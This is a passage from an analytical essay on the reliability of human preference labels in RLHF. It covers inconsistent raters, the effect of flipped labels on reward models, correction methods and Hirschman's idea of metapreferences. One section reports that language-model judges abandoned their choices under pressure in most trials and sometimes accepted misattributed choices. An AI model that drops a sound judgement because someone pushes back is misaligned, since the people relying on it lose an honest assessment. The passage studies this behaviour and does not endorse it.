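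The larger pool has a more serious problem, because the researchers matched prompts but not responses. PRISM's published counts imply about 42,000 pairs in which one person rated two models' different answers to the same opening prompt, which is close to the size of the pool. If the pool consists mostly of these pairs, the 56.4% largely measures how often raters thought one model's answer was better than another's, which is what they were asked to judge.

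The smaller pool has the same fault. Only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses to identical prompts. In 44 of those, the same model had written both responses, and the researchers classified these cases by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
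| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The 44 cases can't show how common this inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many identical responses received similar scores. The researchers also acknowledge that their classification is an interpretation, and nobody asked the raters why their scores differed. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but they had defined non-attitudes partly by whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference.

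Raters may have scored some of these repeats at the same time. One rater gave the same reply scores of 100 and 50. The reply mentions investing tips from earlier in the conversation, so a model is unlikely to have written it word for word in two different conversations. But PRISM regularly displayed two samples from one model together, so the rater may have scored identical texts differently on the same screen. If so, the difference could be due to carelessness or a belief that the two scores ought to differ, but not to a change of mind over time. Even the repeats scored at separate times were probably close together, since the whole task took 70 minutes on average.

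The scores are also ratings, not comparisons. A rater could score similar replies 30 points apart on the slider in different conversations and still choose the warm reply over the blunt one every time.

### Harm ratings for similar requests

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts are requests to an assistant, without responses. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of several thousand seed prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The final 150 include at most two versions of any one seed and favour borderline cases. Two prompts that look alike may therefore differ in harmfulness by design.

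Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts, lowering the similarity threshold to 0.70. This gave them seven pairs of prompts and 673 pairs of ratings. They counted 240 of the rating pairs (35.7%) as inconsistent because the ratings differed by at least 15 points. But they also judged that four of the seven prompt pairs differed in substance. In about 106 of the 240 cases, or more than two-fifths, raters scored the more harmful prompt in one of those four pairs over 15 points higher, which the paper's appendix classes as the correct response.

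In another 31 cases, raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a version that asked for injuries and the cat's decline. These scores are unlikely to reflect the rater's view of harm, and the rater may have misread the scale.

The researchers judged the remaining three pairs to be the same request in different words.

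| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of raters changed their score for the app request by over 30 points, but the average hardly moved because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled. Random variation would produce this pattern, although the wording might also have pushed different people in opposite directions. Only the reactor prompts show a large shift in one direction, and they differ slightly in meaning. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output. The researchers didn't repeat identical prompts, so there is no baseline for how much the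 ratings would have varied anyway. They also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded harm prompts and found a statistically significant shift for one pair.

The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters, first from the full pool and then from only the more consistent half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. The appendix reports that the verdict changed for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%). Using only the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The 18.6% figure may combine these two counts, which total 28 prompts (18.7%), but the paper doesn't explain the calculation. Using a random half of the raters would also change some verdicts, especially on borderline prompts. The researchers don't report that comparison, so it isn't clear how many of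 the reversals are related to consistency.

Their measure of consistency is also doubtful. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores for different prompts on the same theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a question about how schools record grades and 90 to a request for help tracking a stranger. Because both concern privacy, the rater looks inconsistent for distinguishing a harmless request from a harmful one.

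By this measure, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly every prompt on a theme as very harmful will also look consistent, so the measure may have produced the pattern. The abstract also says that removing inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half as much, or about 6.6 points.

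In the two datasets, some raters give very different scores to the same text, or to nearly the same request. The datasets don't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens, and they contain no repeated pairwise choices.

### Asking for the same choice again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tests whether raters repeat their choices, as part of a study of whether people like an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

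| First choice | Same response preferred three days later | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A rater who chooses one response with a probability of 80% would give the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which matches the observed agreement rate. The "much better" choices were more stable, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for choices with larger margins. Raters could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counts as a failure to repeat the choice but isn't a reversal, so at most 32% of choices were reversed. The result therefore gives no clear sign of anything beyond random variation.

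With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to nearly 80%, and the uncertainty is greater still because each person supplied several comparisons. For the "slightly better" choices, the true rate could even be 50%, the rate expected from coin tossing. An AI model had picked the pairs because the two responses differed substantially, and the raters were judging answers to their own questions. Both conditions would tend to make choices more stable than in ordinary rating work, where a rater judges replies to a stranger's questions.

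The same 68% could also arise if raters held firm preferences on 36% of pairs and answered at random on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Converse described the public this way, which is very different from a steady 80% preference on every pair. Repetition alone is a weak test for non-attitudes because it barely distinguishes the two. With three askings, all the answers would match 52% of the time in both cases. With four, they would all match 41% of the time under the steady preference and 44% under the mixture, a difference that would take a large study to detect.

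Because agreement was low, the researchers tested their reward models only on "much better" choices, which left 291 of the 673 pairs where the rater had a preference. This makes the test cleaner but excludes mild preferences, which may be most of what an assistant deals with.

Other judgements about pairs of responses can be steadier than preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, every repeated score was within one point of the original. Scoring within one point is a looser standard than choosing the same side, and two people can agree that responses are different without agreeing on which is better. Still, the result suggests that careful raters can perceive the same thing twice, so careless reading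 is less likely to explain all the instability in preferences.

### Order, instructions and fatigue

The position of an option can sway people who have no other reason to choose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason. Wu also found that raters rarely noticed when shown the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

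Developers can deal with position bias by randomising which side each reply appears on. Suppose a rater's true margin in favour of a warm reply over a blunt one is 1.10, but whichever reply is on the right gains an extra 1 point. The rater picks the warm reply 89% of the time when it is on the right and 52% when it is on the left. With random positions, the average is 71%, slightly below the 75% that the true margin implies. The warm reply still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. However, if the rater sees the pair again with the positions swapped, the two answers match only 52% of the time, which can make the rater look almost random.

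Randomising positions doesn't cancel out the effect of how instructions are worded, since normally every rater reads the same ones. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), even though the raters confirmed that the task was the same. In the paper's own study, ten experienced raters judged 650 items under differently worded instructions, and agreement stayed fairly high. Both results concern agreement between people, so they don't show how often one person would have changed their answer.

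The interface can also change what people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studied choices between sequences of behaviour, as in the early work on simulated robots. It found that redesigning the interface or training people could shift their stated preferences even when the underlying reward stayed the same. It suggests treating raters' judgements as survey answers, which depend partly on how the question is asked. Lambert says the effect of small interface changes on users isn't well studied, and calls interface design more of an art than a science. The size of these effects for chat assistants is therefore unclear.

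Raters get tired during long projects, and their labelling drifts. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in eight batches. Agreement between them, again measured by a version of kappa, was a respectable 0.76 overall but fell by more than 0.32 over the project. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, possibly because they were paying less attention. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets they labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers treat timing as the best predictor of agreement. The finding is suggestive, but 0.98 is so high for a subjective task that the raters may have been conferring when they worked at the same time.

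A single reader's judgments can also change in an orderly way. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function in the story. When the expert repeated the exercise months later, the divisions were in much the same places, but the labels had changed, following a similar sequence that began one step earlier or later. One reader of ancient myths can't represent the people who rate chatbots, but the case shows how a person can notice the same features of a text and later classify them differently. A rater might likewise notice the same warmth in a reply each time, but first count it as helpful and later as padding.

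### Checking raters as they work

Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers build tests into the collection of data, because existing datasets rarely have the same person judge the same response twice. They describe three levels of effort:

| Level | What the developer adds | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Repeats of 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart | 5–10% |
| Targeted | The same, plus reworded versions of 10–15% of items | 15–25% |
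| Research | Retests of 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, reworded items, random order, comparisons between groups of raters, and interviews | 50% or more |

In their example of the light version, five raters each make 2,000 judgements at $0.50 apiece. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The increase would still be 5% at the higher prices Lambert reports for human comparisons, so cost is a weak objection to this version.

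Precision is a bigger concern. The researchers say that 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough to estimate individual consistency. With 20 repeats and a true agreement rate of 68%, the measured rate could fall between about 48% and 88%, so a typical rater would be hard to distinguish from one choosing at random. Their example uses 100 repeats per rater, which narrows the range to roughly 59% to 77%. The time estimate for the targeted version also looks too low. They allow two to four hours of skilled work to write 1,000 pairs of reworded items, which is less than 15 seconds per pair.

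Repeating or rewording a question cannot reveal that raters interpret it differently if each rater's interpretation stays the same. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, each may stick to their own choice every time. Their disagreement looks like a difference in values, but it may only be about what the word means. To find out, developers would have to interview raters or ask them about separate qualities, such as accuracy and tone.

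Deciding what to do with inconsistent raters is harder. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest dropping them or giving them less weight, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that this improves a reward model. It could also reduce the influence of people whose preferences are mild. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred A by 0.1 and 40% preferred B by 3. If they choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, raters in the majority will repeat their answers 50% of the time and those in the minority 91% of the time. A developer who dropped everyone below 60% would remove the whole majority, even though they had answered honestly and carefully. A fairer test would give every rater the same repeated pairs, including some in which one response is plainly better, because a rater who can't repeat those choices probably isn't reading the responses.

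One objection to the whole proposal is that better noise models would make it unnecessary. A developer could extend the Bradley-Terry formula so that raters differ in reliability and position has an effect:

P(rater a prefers the right-hand reply) = σ(λₐ · (r(right) − r(left)) + b)

Here λₐ is the rater's reliability, and b is the advantage of being on the right. If a rater chooses at random, λₐ falls to about zero, so their choices have almost no influence on the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but argue that the four types of answer need different treatment, and that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, which ordinary noise models aren't built to handle. The second argument depends on their doubtful measure of consistency, but the first has some merit. A careful rater with unusual tastes can also end up with a λₐ near zero, because their choices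 don't follow the shared scores. Repeating questions would distinguish this rater from one who chooses at random, because only the careful rater would answer consistently.

Richer models therefore need much of the data that the proposed tests would collect. A developer can estimate b only if positions vary, and can estimate reliability properly only if raters judge some pairs more than once. The effect of the instructions is even harder to estimate. If every rater reads the same guidelines and those guidelines favour warm replies, the fitted scores will favour them too. No noise model can separate that effect from the raters' own preferences unless the developer gives some raters different instructions.

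## How many unreliable labels can a reward model absorb?

Suppose 90% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, but careless clicks reverse some of the recorded choices at random. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the resulting win rate as

observed win rate = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

where p is the true win rate and ε is the flip rate, the share of labels that end up reversed. At a flip rate of 30%, A wins 66% of the recorded comparisons (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and the fitted margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66. The last column below assumes that the starting model was equally likely to give either reply.

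| Labels flipped | Observed win rate of A | Margin | Odds of A to B after training at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1,962 to 1 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 187 to 1 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 28 to 1 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 5 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |

Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, so A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it scores the chosen response in a test pair above the rejected one. This depends only on the order of the scores, so the reward model could be equally accurate on this pair at every flip rate below 50%, even as the margin between the two scores shrinks almost to zero.

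Label flips at a uniform rate also preserve a full ranking. They change every win rate, and therefore every average win rate, by the same formula, so the Borda order stays the same even if raters disagree in ways that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent.

All this assumes plenty of data. When a fraction ε of labels are flipped, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to tell, with the same confidence, which response in a close pair raters prefer. At a flip rate of 30%, that is roughly six times as many.

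Random label flips also differ from the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, points out that a Bradley-Terry rater errs mainly on close pairs, while random flips affect easy and hard pairs equally and produce labels that no reward function can explain. Suppose the true win rates are 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 99% for A over C, as the model requires. If 30% of labels are flipped, the rates become 66%, 66% and 70%. Multiplying the odds for the first two pairs now gives 79% for A over C instead of 70%, so no three scores fit the data.

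### Training on flipped labels

Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF after flipping up to half of the labels. The average margin halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, it had fallen by 17.4 points and was no better than chance.

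Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is too strong for the higher flip rates. The model trained on clean labels was about 17 points better than chance, so a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of that margin.

If every margin shrank by half, a developer could restore the original behaviour by doubling β, but that would also double the effect of random errors in the scores. The scores did contain such errors. DeBERTa picked a different winner from the clean model on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were flipped, and on 20% when 30% were flipped. The flips may not account for all of this disagreement, because two clean models trained from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs.

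Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but two models are too few to establish that, especially when their architectures differ. Gemma's figure of 32.6% is also unexpectedly high, because a perfectly fitted margin would halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower. The figure must partly reflect how the model trained.

Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, while reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. Wu attributes this to small-margin pairs supplying much of what a reward model learns. This fits the Bradley-Terry gradient, which soon becomes small for pairs that the model already predicts well.

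However, the experiment probably exaggerates the harm from wavering raters. A rater who can't decide on a close pair chooses more or less at random, which might turn a 55% win rate into 50%. Wu reversed the label on every close pair, which would turn 55% into 45% and teach the model the wrong order.

Wu then used the damaged reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored the picks with the clean reward model. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption rose, and with half the labels flipped the picks were no better than random ones. Yet every damaged reward model gave its own picks higher scores as N grew. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of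 two. A developer who watched only those scores would think the picks were steadily improving. Because Wu used a reward model to judge the picks, the test measures agreement with that model, not whether people would like the responses.

HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and Wu notes that reward models in production typically have 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cover some of that gap in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, where they flipped labels in four datasets and trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 model-dataset combinations kept over 90% of their best accuracy. The worst result came from one of the largest models, a version of Llama 2 that kept only 79% of its best accuracy on HH-RLHF, so larger models were not always more robust.

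As the flip rate rose, these models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the arithmetic implies. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the model trained on clean labels had been overconfident.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar test that replaced labels with random ones. About half of random labels are right by chance, so replacing 50% of labels is roughly equivalent to flipping 25%. On RewardBench, a standard test where guessing scores about 0.5, the reward model scored 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. With only random labels, it scored 0.532. Together, these results support the arithmetic showing that random errors have to be very common before a reward model gets most pairs wrong.

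### When raters don't notice a swapped choice

Wu's study of human raters used a method called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly switches what a person chose. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the switches.

Wu recruited 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of responses each. After ten of these comparisons, participants saw the response they had chosen on a new page and explained why they chose it. On four of these ten pages, Wu swapped in the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants did not notice 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

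Wu takes this as evidence that raters construct their preferences when asked, but missing a swap does not show that the original choice was unstable. Participants made their choices before the swap, so an ordinary dataset would have recorded the labels correctly, and nobody asked them to choose again. They may have forgotten one of two unfamiliar texts, or assumed that the website had made a mistake and carried on. Some who had not objected at the time described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

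Participants' reasons also suggest that many of their original choices were not arbitrary. In 69 of the 182 undetected swaps, the reasons matched the response the participant had originally chosen, and in 42 they matched the substitute. In the other 71, the reasons were too vague to tell. About three in five of the specific reasons therefore fitted the original choice. AI models did most of this classification, with manual checks.

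The study suggests that showing raters their answers and asking for an explanation is not a reliable way to catch recording errors, because most raters will explain whatever answer appears on the screen.

### How many real labels are wrong

Flipping labels artificially tests how much error a reward model can withstand, but doesn't measure how much error real data contain. Wu's participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and Wu suggests that unstable labels could bring real datasets close to the point where the margin halves. But the agreement rate would be the same if nobody made errors and about two-thirds of people firmly preferred the same response in each pair.

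Wu also infers that HH-RLHF contains 10–15% noise from the fact that researchers and raters agreed on 63% of its pairs. But an agreement rate alone can't show how many labels are wrong, because it doesn't separate errors from differences of taste. Researchers and raters would each be wrong about 25% of the time if every disagreement were a random error and both groups were equally prone to error, but the error rate would be zero if every disagreement were a difference of taste.

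Software can flag suspicious labels, but the share it flags isn't much better as a measure of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a program called Cleanlab, which flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, 6% of UltraFeedback and 4% of HelpSteer. The analysis of HH-RLHF covered 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so it seems to have treated each response separately. Whether a rater chose a response depends on the alternative, so a good response that lost to a better one could easily look mislabelled when it is assessed alone.

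### Are AI judges steadier?

If human raters are unreliable, developers might prefer AI judges. Wu tested fifteen language models from eight companies on 200 pairs each. After a model chose a response, Wu sent it one of three follow-up messages. In the calm misattribution, Wu said the model had preferred the other response and asked what made that one stronger. In the pressure message, Wu named the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. In the control message, Wu named the choice correctly and applied no pressure.

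Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the misattribution, accepting it in no more than 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Pressure was far more effective. Among the thirteen models that received the correct version of the pressure message, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. A rate that high means that the models abandoned many clear choices, not only close calls, which can be reasonable to reconsider.

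The models rarely accepted misattributions, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they had firmer preferences than people. Each model's first answer and its reasons were still in the conversation, whereas the human participants had no record to consult. When Wu asked for the first answer without reasons, acceptance of the misattribution rose significantly in four models, including from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1. Six models still corrected nearly every misattribution, even without their reasons in the conversation. Models were more likely to accept a misattribution if their first preference had been weak.

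For routine labelling, a developer can avoid both problems by asking for each judgement in a new conversation, with no follow-up. The danger is greater if a judge sees another opinion first, as when several judges debate a pair or one reviews another's work. A mistaken opinion could then spread through the panel and look like independent agreement. Context therefore still affects the labels when AI judges replace raters, though in a different way, and the judges bring their own values. Most of the fifteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less swayed by pressure.

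### Errors that more data can't remove

Suppose 60% of attentive raters prefer a short reply to a long one, and random errors flip 30% of the labels. The short reply's expected win rate falls to 54%. With 100 comparisons, the measured rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 64%, so the long reply might appear to win. With 10,000 comparisons, the range narrows to 53–55%, and the short reply is clearly ahead.

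Suppose instead that tired raters skim and are impressed by length, which adds 0.8 to the long reply's score. The short reply then wins only 40% of the time. Collecting 10,000 comparisons narrows the range to 39–41%, which makes the developer more confident in the wrong order. The reward model will also apply the error to prompts no rater has seen, because it can learn to favour length, whereas random flips contain no pattern for it to generalise.

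Systematic errors can come from sources other than raters. Wu describes a bug in the scoring of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. The corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of the examples. The bug went unnoticed for months, until someone inspected the data by hand.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, as long as training can move the model far enough from its starting point. Random error in the labels, modelled as Bradley-Terry noise, doesn't change that pattern. The paper's experiments fitted it closely with and without noise, using up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model instead of people. But going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only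 about 11%, so outweighing noise with more data could be expensive.

Xu and colleagues simulated labeling errors that depended on the content of each pair, including the length of its responses. They used DPO to train Pythia, a one-billion-parameter language model, and measured the accuracy of its implied scores. They also had an AI judge compare the trained model's responses with the starting model's.

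| Dataset | Labels flipped | Accuracy | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden | 0% | 99% | 87% |
| HH_Golden | 10% | 94% | 34% |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 59% | 27% |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | 10% | 62% | 60% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 52% | 64% |

On HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with clearer differences between responses, accuracy remained high when 10% of the labels were flipped, even though the trained model became much worse. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell almost to chance while the responses stayed about as good. Accuracy is evidently a poor guide to the quality of the trained model. These figures come from Pythia, a very small model, so they may not apply to current assistants.

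Some systematic errors are harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, where the labels recorded how strongly raters preferred one response, a consistent shift in how raters used the scale made little difference to the reward model. The damaging errors favour a feature that only one of the two responses has.

### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

The simplest remedy is label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability slightly below 100% for each recorded choice. If the target is 90%, training stops pushing the two scores apart once they differ by 2.20, even when raters are unanimous. This prevents extreme scores but doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

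*Robust DPO* tries to cancel the errors on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives its loss as

[(1 − ε) · loss(recorded label) − ε · loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 30%, the correction counts each recorded label 1.75 times and its reverse −0.75 times. If A won 66% of the recorded comparisons, its corrected share is 0.66 × 1.75 − 0.34 × 0.75, or 90%, which was the true win rate. At a flip rate of 50%, the true win rate can't be recovered because the weights' denominator, 1 minus twice the flip rate, is zero.

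This correction requires the developer to know the flip rate. If no labels were flipped and 34% of raters really preferred B, the correction would shrink that minority to 10%.

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each pair, from features such as length and how predictable the text is. A pair with an estimated 50% flip rate has no influence on training, and above that the method starts to treat the label as reversed. With 40% of labels flipped, their version of DPO reached 79% accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 65% for ordinary DPO. The test favoured the method, because they generated the errors with the same kind of model that the method uses to detect them. In the Pythia experiments on UltraFeedback, the method was more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%. This suggests that it relied on a regular pattern in the errors, which real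 mistakes may not have.

Other methods correct or discard suspicious labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength harmed a reward model, and that reversing their labels improved it. Pan and colleagues' *Optimal Transport* method leaves out examples whose labels conflict with those of similar texts. In tests with simulated errors, it predicted the original labels better than 15 alternatives. They acknowledge that it may fail if errors are systematic. It could also discard sincere minority preferences, since these can also conflict with the labels of similar texts.

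Researchers also can't generally estimate the error rate from unreliable labels alone. A recorded win rate of 66% could mean a 90% preference with 30% of labels flipped, or a 66% preference with no errors. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a small set of trusted labels, from expert checks or repeated judgements, and uses them to estimate how often the others are wrong. With 5% of the training data kept clean, the method explained more of the variation in the true labels than 20 other methods did on all three datasets tested. The errors were again simulated, and the method works on ratings of single responses, with pairwise comparisons left to future work.

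*CleanRM* illustrates noise with a practical response and an empathetic one. It calls both appropriate, but treats the practical response as the true preference and a vote for the empathetic one as a possible error. The replies to the panicking speaker differ in much the same way. If the people who supplied the trusted labels liked blunt advice, the method would learn to treat a preference for the warm reply as a mistake, and vice versa if they liked sympathy.

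## Do preferences exist apart from social relations?

Voting rules and corrections for labelling errors both treat the preferences behind raters' choices as something each rater already has and would have in any other setting. In their 2023 history of RLHF, Lambert and colleagues contrast this with the view of a minority of economists, for whom individual preferences are "always embedded within larger social relations". They say that, on this view, the accuracy of any preference model depends on how the task is defined and on its context.

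They distinguish assumptions, which academics state openly in their theories, from presumptions, which practitioners rely on without stating. Six of these premises relate to social relations. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the panicking speaker and similar prompts.

| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People have preferences and goals | A rater has no view on tone until the task asks for one |
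| Numbers can capture every preference and goal | A rater likes sympathy but wishes they didn't |
| Reward models remain a good target even though preferences shift with time and context | A rater wants sympathy the night before a talk and bluntness a week earlier |
| Pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values | A rater likes the warm reply but has no opinion on how assistants should treat people |
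| One model can represent many users by combining their preferences | Half the users want comfort and half find it irritating |
| RLHF extracts preferences uniformly | A choice about tone counts as much as a choice about medical advice |

Lambert and colleagues present these premises as blind spots to investigate. They ran no experiments on them, so the critique depends on argument and on the works they cite.

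It also combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that preferences have social causes. A stronger one is that a person's preferences depend on the role in which they answer. The strongest is that some ways of forming a preference weaken the case for satisfying it. Someone could agree that all their tastes come from their upbringing and still reject the other two.

### What Hirschman said about metapreferences

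Lambert and colleagues cite a 1984 essay by the economist Albert Hirschman. By their account, economists of this school think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences (metapreferences) and about one another's. *Against Parsimony* (Hirschman, 1985), a longer version of the essay, does begin by criticising economics for its picture of a "self-interested, isolated individual", but Hirschman makes a different point when he discusses metapreferences.

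A metapreference is a preference about which preferences to have. In the essay's Spanish edition, *Contra la simplicidad* (2013), Hirschman explains that people can step back from what they want and ask whether they want to want it. He credits the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 used the word "wanton" for people who lack this ability and simply follow their desires. Hirschman adds that the idea is about human nature in general and has nothing to do, at least initially, with how culture shapes people's tastes. Someone living alone could therefore still wish to have different preferences.

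According to Hirschman, only an occasional change in what a person actually chooses can confirm that a metapreference is real. If metapreferences always matched the person's preferences, they would be mere shadows of them. If they always lost out to those preferences, they would have no effect, and one could doubt that they existed.

Suppose a rater keeps choosing warm replies but wants to rely less on reassurance, and over several months trains themselves to choose blunt ones. An observer who knew the rater's reasons would attribute the change to a metapreference. In the dataset, it would look just like drift caused by tiredness or by an advertising campaign for a sympathetic chatbot, because the records don't include the rater's reasons and usually don't include repeated choices.

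Hirschman uses the idea to distinguish tastes from values. A taste, such as preferring apples to pears, is a preference that people don't argue about. Once someone argues about it, even with themselves, it becomes a value. He complains that economists treat changes in values as changes in taste. Gary Becker, for example, described discrimination in hiring as a "taste for discrimination", and another economist attributed rising protectionism to a "taste for nationalism". Hirschman objects that these labels discourage serious attempts to understand values, and make it seem that the only remedy is to raise the price of acting on them. *Rediscovering Albert Hirschman* (The American Prospect, 2013) quotes the start of a similar passage about raising costs from the 1984 version.

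Here Hirschman comes closer to the social view. He thinks economists overlook how laws can change people's values by stigmatising antisocial behaviour, because they picture citizens as consumers whose tastes are either fixed or arbitrary. He defends legislators who resist relying on pollution charges alone, since a law against pollution may also change how inclined firms are to pollute.

A reward model treats tastes and values alike. If a user asks for help screening job applicants by surname and a rater prefers the reply that complies, that choice enters the dataset in the same form as a preference for a warm reply over a blunt one. Yet the rater might change their mind about the surnames after a short conversation, and could reasonably see no need for one about tone.

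Hirschman's argument therefore supports the critique of RLHF, but for a different reason from the one Lambert and colleagues emphasise. It shows that a choice can conflict with what the same person would endorse on reflection. *"Good and Bad" (not "Good or Bad")* (2016), a paper on Hirschman as a behavioural economist, argues that experiments broadly support many of his complications, including changes of preference under reflection. This is a reason to doubt that one quick choice expresses a person's values, even if nobody else influenced it.

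### Do social causes matter?

It is hard to deny that preferences have social causes. People learn from others what counts as polite, what a good explanation looks like and when sympathy becomes condescending. The economist Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and other economic institutions shape people's values and tastes as well as distributing goods. The 2016 paper on Hirschman reports experimental evidence that market society changes preferences in both good and bad ways.

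Assistants can also shape people's preferences. Lambert and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl in which ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influenced users' judgements. If people who use assistants every day later work as raters, their choices will partly reflect what they came to expect from earlier assistants. A developer could then mistake the influence of its own product for independent evidence that people like it.

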